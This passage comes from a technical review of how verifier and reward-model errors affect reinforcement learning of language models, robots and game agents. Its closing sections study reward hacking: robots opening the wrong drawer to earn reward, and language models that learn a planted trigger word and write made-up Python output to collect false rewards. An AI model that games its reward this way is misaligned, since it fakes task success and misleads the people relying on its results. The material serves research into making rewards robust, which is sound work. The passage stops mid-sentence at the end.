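The direction of learning matches the prediction in every row. The noisy runs with positive J also ended below the clean run, as expected if they learned more slowly over a fixed number of steps. The experiment was too short to show whether they would have caught up, and Rad and colleagues do not answer that question.

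The two rows with J = 0.3 support the claim that false positives do more harm on hard problems. For a prompt with p = 0.872, the average before training, J/σ is 1.56 with only false negatives and 0.68 with only false positives. Learning should therefore start about 2.3 times as fast with only false negatives, and the measured gain was 1.8 times as large. The comparison is rough because the share of wrong answers varies greatly between problems. Rad and colleagues attribute the difference to the 1/t and 1/t² rates, but under those rates the verifier with only false positives should have done better, and it did worse.

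The equation underestimates the drop at J = −0.1. At p = 0.872, it implies that the model should get worse about a fifteenth as fast as clean training improves it, but the model lost 12.6 points while clean training gained only 8. This may be partly because a failing model writes longer answers, some of which exceed the length limit and get no reward even if they were on the way to a correct solution. These additional false negatives lower J further.

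### Flipping one answer or the whole group

The errors so far affected each answer independently, but one fault can also affect many answers at once. If the answer key for a question is wrong, for example, the verifier rejects every correct answer to it. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) compared errors that affect single answers with errors that affect the whole group of answers to a problem. They trained models on 374 short Python problems, each with three tests, and measured the average share of tests passed on 90 other problems. They drew new random errors each time a problem came up, but never altered the 0.25-point penalty for a missing code block.

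The table shows the best score of each model when 10% of the verdicts were wrong.

| What flips together | Qwen3 8B | GLM4 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (clean training) | 0.900 | 0.905 |
| All tests for all answers | 0.891 | 0.900 |
| One test for all answers | 0.893 | 0.891 |
| All tests for one answer | 0.864 | 0.866 |
| One test for one answer | 0.854 | 0.875 |

Errors shared by the whole group lowered performance by at most 1.4 points, while errors in single answers lowered it by 3.0 to 4.6. Most of the noisy settings had only one or two runs, so the exact differences are uncertain, but the pattern was the same for both models. All four noisy settings have the same average reward for a given answer and differ only in how errors occur together.

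GRPO compares rewards within a group, which helps explain the pattern. If every reward in a group flips, every advantage changes sign. When this happens to 10% of groups, the update is correct for 90% of groups and reversed for the rest, so on average it is 80% of the clean update. If all the answers in a group are wrong, flipping their rewards changes nothing, because the rewards remain equal and every advantage stays at zero.

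Flipping the rewards of individual answers creates differences between answers that should score the same. Suppose all eight answers to a hard problem are wrong, and each has a 10% chance of a false positive. In 57% of such groups, at least one wrong answer gets a reward. If exactly one does, its advantage is +2.65 and the others get −0.38 each. These updates cancel out over many groups, but each one changes the policy in a random direction. They could be common on problems unfamiliar to the model, where many groups contain no correct answer.

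Plesner and colleagues also analysed a version in which one random draw decides whether all correct answers in a group lose their reward, and another decides whether all wrong answers gain one. With 30% false negatives and 10% false positives, there is a 63% chance that neither error occurs and the update is clean. There is a 3% chance that both occur, which reverses the update. In the remaining 34% of cases, only one error occurs, so all the rewards become equal and the model learns nothing from the group. The average update is 0.63 − 0.03 = 0.60 of the clean one, which again equals J. Swapping the two error rates changes none of these figures, so false positives and false negatives have the same effect when the whole group shares them.

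Qwen3 8B tolerated quite high rates of whole-group flips. Its score after clean training, averaged over two late evaluations, was 0.890. After noisy training, the score was within 1 point of that at every flip rate tested up to 20%, and 2 points lower at 30%. The uncertainty is larger than these differences, since the 95% interval at 20% runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. The score fell substantially at 40%. At that rate, the model solved 75.6% of problems on the first try, compared with 81.4% after clean training, but it solved as many within 16 tries as the cleanly trained model did.

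A smaller test on graduate-level science questions gave a similar result. Qwen3 8B scored 0.540 before training, 0.600 after clean training and 0.603 after training with 30% of groups flipped. Plesner and colleagues ran each setting only once and used a different training algorithm for this test.

### Why some models lose much more

In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) tested even higher error rates in mathematics. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 57,000 problems using PPO with no KL penalty and four answers per question, and flipped all the rewards for a randomly chosen share of questions. With clean rewards, accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose from about 5% to a peak of 75.85%. With 40% of questions flipped, where J is 0.2, it reached 72.02%. At 50%, where J is zero, training failed.

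Lv and colleagues did not test flips of single answers, because they expected these to make rewards sparser and slow learning without much effect on the final result. They considered correct answers that lose their reward but not wrong answers that gain one. Plesner and colleagues found that single-answer flips did more damage than whole-question flips, but they used GRPO, while Lv and colleagues used PPO. The two algorithms also respond differently when a whole question flips. PPO's baseline comes from a value function instead of the group, so if all four answers are wrong and all get a reward, PPO can reinforce all four.

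Learned reward models gave a similar result. Lv and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B to answer open-ended questions using reward models that were 85%, 75% and 65% accurate on pairs of one good and one bad answer (J values of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3). In comparisons judged by GPT-4o, training with the 85% reward model beat training with the 75% one by a net 4% of comparisons, but beat training with the 65% one by much more. A reward model's errors are rarely random, so this only loosely tests the theory.

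Other models tolerated less noise. According to Gupta and Joshi, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed in the mathematics experiment when rewards were flipped for 30% of questions. At that rate J is 0.4, so the equation predicts slower learning, not collapse. Lv and colleagues attribute the failure to the model's weak reasoning ability, since it also did poorly with clean rewards.

This kind of training may be unstable even with clean rewards. In the programming experiments of Plesner and colleagues, one model peaked at 0.658 with clean rewards and ended at 0.505. With 10% of groups flipped, the same model peaked at 0.651 and ended at 0.542. Random errors can't be the cause of the decline, since it also happened without them. They could still make an unstable run fail sooner, because they weaken the signal that corrects bad updates.

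The largest losses come from *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) by El Mansouri and colleagues. Gupta and Joshi report that random reward flips in that study lowered performance by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending strongly on the model. Training used a fixed number of passes through the data and a KL penalty but left out ratio clipping, a standard part of PPO and GRPO that stops reinforcing a token (a word or part of a word) once its probability has changed by more than a set fraction, often 20%. In a short test, restoring clipping raised the result with noisy rewards by about 6 points.

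The studies disagree less than their headline results suggest, because they used different errors and different training methods:

| Experiment | Model and task | What flips | Training | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rad and colleagues | Qwen2.5-3B, code | Single answers | GRPO with clipping, no KL penalty, 1,410 steps | 18.6% at J = 0.7, 20.8% clean |
| Plesner and colleagues | Qwen3 8B, code | Whole groups, 30% | GRPO | About 2 points below clean |
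| Lv and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | Whole questions, 40% | PPO, no KL penalty | 72.02%, 75.85% clean |
| *Noise-corrected GRPO* | Several models | Single answers | GRPO with KL penalty, no clipping, fixed passes | 0.2 to 30.7 points below clean |

We expect three features of *Noise-corrected GRPO* to increase the accuracy loss. Its training budget is fixed, so slower learning lowers final accuracy. Its KL penalty makes part of the loss permanent. It does not use clipping, so a random error can change the policy more. It also flips the rewards of single answers, which was the more harmful kind of error in the experiments of Plesner and colleagues. No experiment has changed these features one at a time across the same models, so we do not know how much each contributes.

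### When random rewards seem to help

In *Spurious Rewards*, a 2025 study, Shao, Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on random rewards and raised its MATH-500 accuracy by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. The gain from random rewards is unexpected because J is zero when a coin toss decides each reward, so the model should not improve. Gupta and Joshi note that the gain largely disappeared on AIME 2025, a newer mathematics test, and that models from the Llama and OLMo2 families improved little or got worse.

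Shao and colleagues attribute the gain to clipping. With a 20% limit, a token's probability can rise from 0.5 to 0.6 in one update, but only from 0.01 to 0.012. Clipping could therefore strengthen what the model already tends to do, even if the rewards carry no information. Qwen2.5-Math often reasons by writing code, which works well on these problems.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) tested whether clipping explains the gain from random rewards in *Exploration vs Exploitation* by training the same model with and without it. Accuracy often improved without clipping and sometimes declined with it, so clipping cannot be necessary for the gain. They also calculated that the part of the update due to clipping was at least 17 times smaller than the rest. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because, with random rewards, the larger part averages to zero, so the small but consistent effect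 of clipping could still matter over many updates.

In their runs, the model's answers became more uniform with clipping and more varied without it, and accuracy could rise in either case. Clipping also kept training stable. Without it, a version of Llama-3.1-8B trained on the outputs of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 improved from 65.6% to 76.6% on MATH-500 within 100 steps of random rewards, but around step 150 its updates became extremely large and its accuracy dropped sharply.

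Another explanation is that the model's training data already included the test problems. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. Random rewards might then make it easier for the model to recall memorised answers. In the same study, which Gupta and Joshi summarise, only correct rewards produced stable gains on a benchmark that could not have been in the training data.

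Chen and colleagues reject memorisation as the cause, because the Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs also improved with random rewards, while the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B did not improve as much. But they also say that both the original Llama model and DeepSeek-R1 show signs of exposure to MATH-500. The comparison therefore shows that exposure to the test is not enough to produce the gain, but it may still be necessary.

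Chen and colleagues argue instead that strong models benefit more. They calculate how much useful signal a random reward destroys. If n of G answers are correct, the correct answers should receive a total centred reward of n(G − n)/G, and random rewards reduce this total by the same amount on average:

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{loss}] = \frac{n(G-n)}{G}$$

With 16 answers, the loss is 4 when 8 are correct and 3 when 12 are correct. A strong model therefore loses less, which may explain why its accuracy fluctuates less. But the loss is also 3 when only 4 are correct. In every case the loss equals the entire useful signal, so on average nothing remains to teach the model which answers are right. The calculation can explain why random rewards harm a strong model less, but not why they improve it.

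A model's training before reinforcement learning seems to matter more than its size or design. With random rewards, the original Llama-3.1-8B got worse, while a version further trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs improved. The two models differ only in that extra training, which could have added reasoning skill, useful habits or knowledge of the test problems. The experiment cannot show which.

The effect of reward errors also depends on the task. In *Mirage or Method?* (2025), rewards unrelated to correctness helped a Llama model on only two types of task, Operation and Counterfactual. Llama and Qwen models both improved in some settings even though they differed in how often they wrote code while reasoning, so a habit of writing code can't explain all the gains.

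Lv and colleagues provide more direct evidence that a model can improve without learning which answers are correct. They gave Qwen2.5-7B a reward of 0.025 each time it used one of 40 phrases such as "First I need to", up to a total of 1, with a penalty for repetition. They never checked the final answer. Accuracy on MATH-500 still rose from about 5% to a peak of 70.21%. Accuracy later fell because the model kept reconsidering its solutions until it ran out of space for a final answer. Most of the initial gain must have come from abilities the model already had.

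This weakens the case that the same model tolerates very noisy rewards. The model reached 75.85% with clean rewards, only 5.64 points higher than with the phrase reward, so at most a small part of the improvement depended on checking answers. Flipping the rewards for 40% of the questions lowered its score by 3.83 points, about two-thirds of that difference.

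## Why false rewards can harm exploration more than missed ones

The language models in the last experiments usually solved some problems before training began, so they had correct answers to reinforce. A robot or game agent may take thousands of actions before it earns its first true reward. Until then, it has to explore by trying actions without knowing which ones will earn a reward. A false negative leaves the agent searching as before, but a false positive can lead it to search in the wrong place or stop searching.

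Experiments since 2019 have mostly found that false positives do more damage than false negatives in such tasks. The size of the difference depends on where the errors occur and on whether the agent has another way to find the goal.

### Flipping the rewards of a robot arm

Lin, Baweja and Held (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning without Ground-Truth State*, wanted robots to learn from camera images alone. One task was to push a rope into a given shape, and a rope's shape is hard to measure with sensors. Any reward computed from images will sometimes be wrong, so they tested whether false rewards or missed ones do more harm.

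In one test, a robot arm had to move its hand near a target point. In some runs the researchers flipped each negative reward to positive with a fixed probability (false positives), and in others they flipped positive rewards to negative (false negatives). The arm still learned with a very high false negative rate, but its performance dropped sharply as the false positive rate rose. The researchers explain that an agent that misses its reward at one successful position can still collect it at another, while a false positive encourages the agent to return to a position where the task is not done.

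That explanation fits systematic errors better than the random flips in this test, which don't favour any one wrong position. False rewards probably do more harm here partly because an untrained arm is rarely at the target. A given false positive rate therefore produces far more errors than an equal false negative rate, even though both give the same Youden's J. The same is true of a verifier when most answers are wrong.

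Lin and colleagues then used a reward with no false positives, which is positive only if the camera image is identical to the goal image. In practice two images almost never match exactly, so nearly every success becomes a false negative. Goal relabelling makes learning possible anyway. After a move, the algorithm treats the resulting image as the goal, which makes a positive reward correct by definition. About 45% of the training samples received positive rewards this way. The agents did about as well as agents whose rewards came from the true state, and the method also worked for the rope. Missed rewards did little harm here because relabelling supplied many correct positive rewards.

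### Rewarding similarity to an instruction

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*, studied game agents with rewards from vision-language models, which are networks trained to relate pictures to text. The network turns the agent's recent screen images into one list of numbers, a, and an instruction such as "climb down the middle ladder" into another, b. The reward is their cosine similarity:

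$$\text{similarity} = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a \rVert\,\lVert b \rVert}$$

Cosine similarity equals 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. It can be high even when the agent did not follow the instruction. Suppose the first number represents taking a pill and the second represents its colour, with 1 for red and −1 for blue. If the instruction "take the red pill" becomes (3, 1) and a clip of the agent taking the blue pill becomes (3, −1), their similarity is 0.8, even though the agent took the wrong pill.

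The agent follows a walkthrough, a fixed list of instructions. It collects rewards for the current instruction until they add up to 2, then moves on to the next. Four false rewards of 0.5 would therefore make the agent move on from an instruction it never carried out.

To look for such errors, Huang and colleagues took matching pairs of clips and instructions and altered the clip or the instruction so that they no longer matched. They added "do not" to the instruction, played the clip backwards, removed half of a two-part task, or swapped the order of its parts. The mismatched pairs still scored high, even though training had included similar pairs as negative examples. With such a reward, an agent told to pick up a tool and then fix a machine can earn a lot for just picking up the tool. An agent told to turn off a machine before servicing it can earn a lot for servicing it first.

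These errors also appeared during training. In Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari adventure game, agents collected rewards across large parts of a room, even for falling off cliffs. In Minigrid, a grid world made of simple shapes, false positives were also common, but agents often got no reward when they reached their goal.

### Worse than no added reward

Huang and colleagues compared these agents with one that received a novelty bonus, an extra reward for observations unlike its earlier ones. All the agents used PPO. The scores combine the success rates on each game's subtasks.

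| Reward added to the game's own | Montezuma's Revenge | Minigrid | Crafter | Average difference from novelty bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.151 | 24.9 | 16.8 | −28% |
| Novelty bonus | 0.174 | 55.5 | 19.7 | – |
| Similarity, latest image only | 0.142 | 12.4 | 9.4 | −49% |
| Similarity, recent changes | 0.150 | 19.4 | 10.8 | −41% |

The two agents with similarity rewards scored 41% and 49% below the novelty agent on average. In Minigrid and in Crafter, a survival game similar to Minecraft, they also did worse than an agent with no added reward. Even when they were given the novelty bonus as well, they scored only 17.3 and 30.9 in Minigrid, compared with 55.5 for the novelty bonus alone.

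The Crafter result is surprising because both reward models had a reported precision of 0.98 on test data, so 98% of the clips they accepted matched the instruction. But precision depends on what share of the clips are correct. Suppose a reward model accepts 97% of correct clips and 2% of wrong ones. On a test set with 100 of each, it accepts 97 correct clips and 2 wrong ones, so its precision is 0.98. An untrained agent might do the right thing in only 1 clip in 1,000. Out of those 1,000 clips, the same model would accept about 1 correct clip and 20 wrong ones, and its precision would fall to about 5%. The error rates may also rise, because the reward models were trained on expert play, which contains few of the mistakes a beginner makes.

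The precision may be overstated. For one of the two models, the reported recall (the share of correct clips it accepted) was 0.97, and the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.85. These figures imply a precision of about 0.76, unless Huang and colleagues averaged the measures in different ways.

Crafter is also a poor test of reward errors because the walkthrough itself hindered the agent. It listed the steps for mining a diamond but not how to respond to a zombie attack, so even a perfect reward for following it could have lowered the score. Leaving Crafter out hardly changes the averages, which become 48% and 39% below the novelty agent. However, most of the remaining gap comes from Minigrid, where the rewards had many errors of both kinds. The comparison therefore shows that these rewards were harmful, but not how much of the harm came from false positives.

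### Perfect, misplaced and out-of-order rewards

For a more controlled test, Huang and colleagues replaced the vision-language model with rewards computed from the internal state of Montezuma's Revenge. The agent had to leave through a door that needed a key. A perfect reward function rewarded each instruction only when the agent had completed it and all the earlier ones. A second version also gave small rewards for coming near a target, and a third rewarded instructions completed in any order. The last column of the table is the area under the reward curve, which is larger when the agent learns sooner.

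| Instruction reward | Novelty bonus | Success | Area under curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 0% | – |
| None | Yes | 100% | 0.550 |
| Perfect | No | 100% | 0.287 |
| Perfect | Yes | 100% | 0.608 |
| False positives near targets | Yes | 73.3% | 0.183 |
| Order ignored | Yes | 16.7% | 0.051 |

When there were false positives near the targets, the agent could earn a reward for falling off a cliff beside a target, and it visited such dead ends more often. When the reward ignored the order of the instructions, the agent kept following the last one, "walk left to the door", without having fetched the key. Completing every instruction would still have earned the most reward, but the agent rarely got that far, even with the novelty bonus.

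Huang and colleagues treat the agent with only the novelty bonus as an extreme case of false negatives, since it never receives an instruction reward. It still succeeded every time, so they conclude that false negatives do less harm than false positives. That conclusion holds only when the agent has another way to find the goal, such as the novelty bonus. Without the bonus, removing every instruction reward lowers success from 100% to 0%.

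The novelty agent learned faster than the agent that received only perfect instruction rewards. It found a shortcut by jumping straight to a rope, while the walkthrough's route went over a ladder and a conveyor belt. Following correct rewards can therefore slow learning if the instructions describe a poor route.

Another test varied the amount of each error. The false negative version removed the reward from x% of the subgoals, and the false positive version added a one-time reward of 0.1 in x% of the map. Scores fell more with the false positives, but the same percentage can change the total reward by very different amounts. On a map with 2,000 locations and 20 subgoals worth 1 point each, 10% false negatives would remove 2 points, while 10% false positives would add 200 rewards worth 20 points in total, as much as all the true rewards. A fairer test would remove and add the same amount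 of reward.

Huang and colleagues also acknowledge that their tasks, where true rewards are extremely rare, may exaggerate the harm from false positives. Rewards for partly correct behaviour can help an agent explore, though they recommend keeping such rewards low.

### Why overestimates can be worse in theory

Heuristic-guided reinforcement learning, which Cheng, Kolobov and Swaminathan introduced in 2021, offers a theoretical explanation. A heuristic h(s) is a guess at V*(s), the total future reward from state s under the best policy. The agent receives part of this guess as an added reward and discounts the future more heavily in return:

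$$\tilde r(s,a) = r(s,a) + (1-\beta)\,\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[h(s')], \qquad \tilde\gamma = \beta\gamma$$

The heuristic has no effect when β is 1, while at 0 the agent looks only one step ahead and relies on the heuristic for everything beyond that. Huang and colleagues treat progress through the instructions as a heuristic, because an agent that has completed more of them should be closer to the goal. A false positive therefore makes the heuristic too high, and a false negative makes it too low.

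The agent's shortfall compared with the best policy has two parts. One is regret, which comes from not having fully learned the modified task. The other is bias, which comes from training on the modified task instead of the original one. The bias has an upper bound:

$$\text{Bias} \le (1-\beta)\gamma\left(\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}(\beta\gamma)^{t-1}\big(V^*(s_t)-h(s_t)\big)}_{\text{underestimate term}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\gamma^{t-1}\big(h(s_t)-\tilde V^*(s_t)\big)}_{\text{overestimate term}}\right)$$

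Here Ṽ* is the best possible value in the modified task. The underestimate term sums errors along the route of the best policy, π*, and the overestimate term sums them along the route of the agent's own policy, π.

The agent's route changes as it learns, while the best policy's route stays fixed. An overestimated state attracts the agent, which may then find more of them nearby, so the overestimate term can keep growing. This term also gives later errors more weight than the underestimate term does. With γ = 0.9 and β = 0.5, a difference of 0.1 at every step adds up to 0.18 in the underestimate term and 1.0 in the overestimate term.

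The overestimate term can't be positive if the heuristic is pessimistic, meaning that in every state, looking one step ahead under the best action gives a value at least as high as the heuristic. A single overestimate can violate this condition, but it adds almost no bias if the agent hardly ever visits that state. Overestimating every state by the same amount wouldn't change the bias, because the two terms would cancel.

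False negatives also do harm according to the formula, although Huang and colleagues say that they leave the upper bound unchanged. If a state's true value is 0.8, lowering the heuristic there from 0.7 to 0 raises its contribution to the underestimate term from 0.1 to 0.8 before discounting. A heuristic of 0 everywhere is pessimistic, but it leaves the agent short-sighted and without guidance. With γ = 0.9 and β = 0.5, watering the fern on the office robot's fifth step is worth only 0.45⁴, or 0.04, at the start, instead of 0.656. The bound explains how false positives can do much more harm than false negatives, but it doesn't show that they always will.

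### A stricter reward

Huang and colleagues propose a reward called BiMI, short for binary mutual information, which accepts more false negatives in exchange for fewer false positives:

$$r_{\text{BiMI}} = \max\big(\mathbf{1}[\text{similarity} \ge \hat q] - p(l),\; 0\big)$$

The bracket equals 1 if the similarity reaches a threshold, q̂, and 0 otherwise. The threshold is set using examples of correct behaviour, with the aim of accepting at least 90% of them. The agent receives the reward once and then moves on to the next instruction, so it can't collect the same false reward repeatedly until the total outweighs a true one. The term p(l) is the share of steps in the previous round of training at which instruction l passed the threshold. An instruction that passes 2% of the time gives a reward of 0.98, while one that passes 60% of the time, probably often by mistake, gives only 0.40.

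The table shows the results for the reward model that sees only the latest image.

| Added reward | Montezuma's Revenge | Minigrid | Crafter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity | 0.142 | 12.4 | 9.4 |
| Threshold and single payment only | 0.137 | 31.2 | 10.7 |
| BiMI | 0.162 | 37.5 | 8.0 |
| Novelty bonus | 0.174 | 55.5 | 19.7 |
| Novelty bonus and similarity | 0.176 | 17.3 | 10.4 |
| Novelty bonus and BiMI | 0.267 | 57.7 | 11.0 |

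BiMI improved on the similarity reward by an average of 67% for this model and 22% for the other. In Minigrid, most of the gain came from using the threshold and giving the reward only once. But BiMI with the novelty bonus scored about the same there as the novelty bonus alone, so BiMI kept the instruction reward from doing harm but didn't make it useful. In Montezuma's Revenge, the combination clearly beat the novelty bonus alone.

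BiMI failed in Crafter, where subtracting p(l) lowered the score. The subtraction reduces frequent rewards, but these can be correct in Crafter because a player has to drink water and repeat other tasks to survive. Every version with instruction rewards also scored below the agent with no added reward, which scored 16.8, as we would expect if the walkthrough was part of the problem.

*VLAW* (2026) later used a similar threshold in robotics. A vision-language model answered "yes" too often when asked whether a robot had succeeded. Counting an attempt as a success only if the probability of "yes" was above 0.8 substantially reduced false positives among 40 hand-labelled attempts.

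In three simulated tasks in *RoboReward*, however, robots learned faster from a learned score for partial progress than from a learned yes-or-no reward for success. Their policies had already learned from demonstrations, so they may have needed less protection from false positives during exploration and gained more from feedback on near misses.

### What newer robot experiments add

Zhang, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *RoboStep*, compared false and missed rewards at equal rates. Their method divides a robot's task into steps and uses a vision-language model to check whether the current step is complete. If the model judges the step complete, the robot receives a bonus, the reward switches to the next step, and the policy is told which step it is now on. They replaced the model with a program that made random errors at set rates, and trained 252 policies on three simulated tasks.

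The policies succeeded 94.0% of the time without reward errors, 66.0% with 30% false negatives, and 21.8% with 30% false positives. A rejected step is checked again later, but a wrongly accepted step is never undone. At these error rates, over three checks, a completed step has a 2.7% chance of being rejected every time, while an unfinished one has a 66% chance of being accepted at least once.

*What Matters in Orchestrating Robot Policies* (2026) reports a similar pattern for robots that use a success detector to decide when to move on to the next command, without further training. An error rate of 10% did no harm, but at higher rates false positives hurt performance drastically and false negatives only moderately. The study lists as a limitation that its errors were independent from one moment to the next. A real detector that misses a success may keep missing it, in which case further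 checks won't help.

The effect of errors from real models is harder to predict from their error rates. When Zhang and colleagues used vision-language models to check a sweeping task, one model with a false positive rate of 89.5% produced a policy that succeeded 58% of the time, while another with a rate of 69.5% produced a policy that never succeeded. In a lever-pulling task, the model with the lowest false positive rate, 38.5%, also led to no successes. Each success rate comes from a single training run, so chance may explain some of these results, and where the errors occur probably matters too.

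The newest reward models can still work less well than a rare but correct reward. Zhang and colleagues trained policies from scratch on 75 simulated tasks. A reward given only for finishing the task gave an average success rate of 8.8%. Four of five recent visual progress rewards did worse, at 4.4% to 8.1%, and the fifth reached 11.8%. Their own method reached 49.0%, but it also used object positions and other information from the simulator.

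Robots that start with some skill can often improve despite many false positives. In an experiment by Liang and colleagues, a real robot arm moved a bowl onto a table in 20% of attempts before training. The smaller *RoboReward* model gave 45 false positives and only 6 correct positives during training, but success still rose to 55%. Their own model, Robometer, gave 18 correct positives and no false ones, and success reached 85%.

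The same false positives prevented any improvement in a two-stage task, where the robot had to put corn in a pot and then put the lid on. The RoboReward model often accepted corn that had landed near the pot, which let the robot move on to the lid. The policy learned to drop the corn in various parts of the dish rack, and success stayed at 20%, compared with 70% for Robometer. As in Montezuma's Revenge, false positives did the most damage when they let the agent skip a step it needed later.

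Test accuracy was also more informative for these robots than it was in Crafter. In the simulated tasks of *RoboReward*, the accuracy of a reward model on new recordings had a correlation of 0.83 with the success of the policy trained on it. On a real robot, the ranking of the rewards matched their accuracy:

| Source of reward | Moving a toy monkey | Opening a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 5% | 10% |
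| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| Larger *RoboReward* model | 50% | 80% |
| Human | 75% | 90% |

False positives can also become more frequent while success rises. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) used Robometer's score to train a simulated robot to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. Success rose by 10.2 percentage points, but failures in which the robot opened the wrong drawer rose by 10.9 points. Training on the true measure of success raised success by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.6, a change too small to distinguish from zero.

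Before training, successes scored 0.64 on average, wrong-drawer failures (the false positives) 0.61, and all attempts together 0.32. Most failures made little progress and scored very low, so training replaced them with both successes and wrong-drawer failures. Luo and colleagues derive the general rule that, under weak optimisation, a behaviour becomes more common if it scores higher on average than the behaviours it competes with.

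They tested the rule on a task where the robot had to stack a red cube and ignore a similar one. In one arrangement, the wrong cube competed directly with the right one and scored higher on average (0.67 against 0.55). They predicted before training that stacking the wrong cube would become more common, and it rose from 20% to 69% of attempts. In two other arrangements, where the right cube had the advantage, these mistakes disappeared during training.

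## When the agent learns to trigger reward errors

The simulated robot that stacked the wrong cube more and more often was reward hacking, which means it earned reward through its reward model's mistakes instead of by doing the task better. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) uses the term only when the reward the agent receives rises between two points in training while the true reward falls. Other researchers also use it when the true reward only stops improving.

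To exploit a systematic false positive, an agent must sometimes produce its trigger, the property of an answer that sets off the error.

### How an occasional error becomes a habit

Suppose the verifier for the office's watering plans accepts correct answers, but also any answer that includes a table. The language model writes eight answers to a prompt. Two are correct and have no table, and one of the six wrong answers has a table. A perfect verifier would give the correct answers an advantage of +1.73 and the wrong ones −0.58. This verifier also rewards the wrong answer with the table, so all three rewarded answers get +1.29. The update makes tables slightly more likely. Because the same network answers every prompt, tables also become more likely on other prompts, which leads to more false rewards.

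Other prompts can also weaken such a habit, as Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, show. Suppose a model gives the same wrong answer equally often on every question, and the verifier accepts it on a share u of the questions. Let V be the model's average reward on each question. Before any division by the standard deviation, the wrong answer has an advantage of 1 − V where the verifier accepts it and −V where the verifier rejects it. If updates carry over equally between all questions, the overall push on the wrong answer is

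$$u(1-V) - (1-u)V = u - V$$

With an average reward of 0.5, a wrong answer that passes on 70% of questions gets a push of +0.2 and becomes more common, while one that passes on 30% gets −0.2 and becomes rarer. The push can change sign during training. Once the average reward reaches 0.8, the answer that passes on 70% of questions gets −0.1.

Li and colleagues tested this on 64 multiplication questions with a tiny network of about 100,000 parameters. The verifier accepted the right answer and one wrong answer to each question, so its false positive rate stayed the same while they varied how many questions had the same wrong answer. Before training, about 13% of rewarded answers were wrong. GRPO lowered this share by 10 percentage points when every question had its own wrong answer, and raised it by 66 points when all the questions had the same one. In a related test where each question had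 its own copy of the network, sharing a wrong answer made almost no difference. Very large updates could spread even a wrong answer that the verifier accepted on only one question.

An agent's tendency to give wrong answers that the verifier accepts can reinforce itself. Let p be the share of answers that the verifier accepts, and q the share of accepted answers that are wrong. The share of correct answers is p(1 − q). If p rises from 50% to 60% while q rises from 10% to 30%, the average reward goes up, but the share of correct answers falls from 45% to 42%. Moya and colleagues show that accepted errors contribute to each update in proportion to q, so a larger q pushes the agent more strongly towards such errors. However, q doesn't always grow, because learning to avoid rejected answers may also favour correct answers over accepted errors, and that effect can outweigh the push.

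### Planted errors in an arithmetic task

Egashira and colleagues studied exploitable errors by adding them to an otherwise perfect verifier. The task was to add and subtract three to six decimal numbers, as in 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They trained two language models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, for up to 500 steps with a variant of GRPO. At each step, each model wrote four answers to each of 64 new questions.

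The results fall into four categories. In the ideal case, the verifier makes almost no errors. In a delay, the true reward lags behind clean training but eventually reaches a similar level. In a plateau, the true reward stops rising before it reaches that level. In a collapse, the true reward falls during training, often to near zero. The table shows how often each model answered new questions correctly on a single try.

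| Planted error | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20.6% | 16.2% | – |
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% | Ideal |
| Random false positives, 50% | 82.2% | 87.4% | Delay |
| Random false negatives, 50% | 84.1% | 80.0% | Delay |
| Rejects correct answers in a common format | 85.2% | 93.0% | Delay |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% | Plateau |
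| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% | Plateau |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% | Collapse |

A delay can be hard to tell from a plateau. After 500 steps with 50% random false negatives, OLMo was still 13.5 points below clean training, and the experiment doesn't show whether it would have caught up.

The verifier that tolerated near misses was accepting almost every wrong answer by about step 50. Whole groups then got the same reward, which left the model little to learn from. But the model kept what it had learned, because approximately correct arithmetic doesn't conflict with exact arithmetic.

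The two trigger words led to different behaviour. With "Certainly", the models put the word at the start and then mostly reasoned correctly. Given 16 tries per question, this Qwen model solved 90.0% of the questions, close to the 91.0% after clean training. It could still do the arithmetic, but less reliably. With "python", the models replaced their usual solution with Python-like code, which they could not run, and made up its output. One such answer to the sum above was about −33, while the right answer is 79.637.

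The same outcomes appeared in three repeated runs and in a larger model, OLMo3-32B.

### Why one word stalls training and another ruins it

Egashira and colleagues explain the difference with the trigger's conditional advantage, which measures whether answers containing the trigger tend to be better or worse than the others. They score a sample of answers with the perfect verifier, compute each answer's advantage A*, and average it over the set S of answers that contain trigger t:

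$$C(t) = \frac{1}{|S_t|}\sum_{i \in S_t} A^*_i$$

In another group of eight answers, two are correct and have an advantage of +1.73, while the other six have −0.58. If "Certainly" appears in one correct and one wrong answer, its conditional advantage is (1.73 − 0.58)/2, or +0.58. If "python" appears in two wrong answers, its conditional advantage is −0.58. A verifier that accepts every "python" answer would reward those two as well as the two correct ones, so all four would have an advantage of +1. Training would then reinforce code with made-up output as strongly as correct arithmetic. Once nearly every answer contains "python", nearly every answer gets the same reward, so training no longer pushes the model away from this behavior.

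The trigger's initial frequency also matters. To separate the two factors, the researchers used phrases of three tokens as triggers and trained OLMo once with each of 51 phrases. These four runs are typical:

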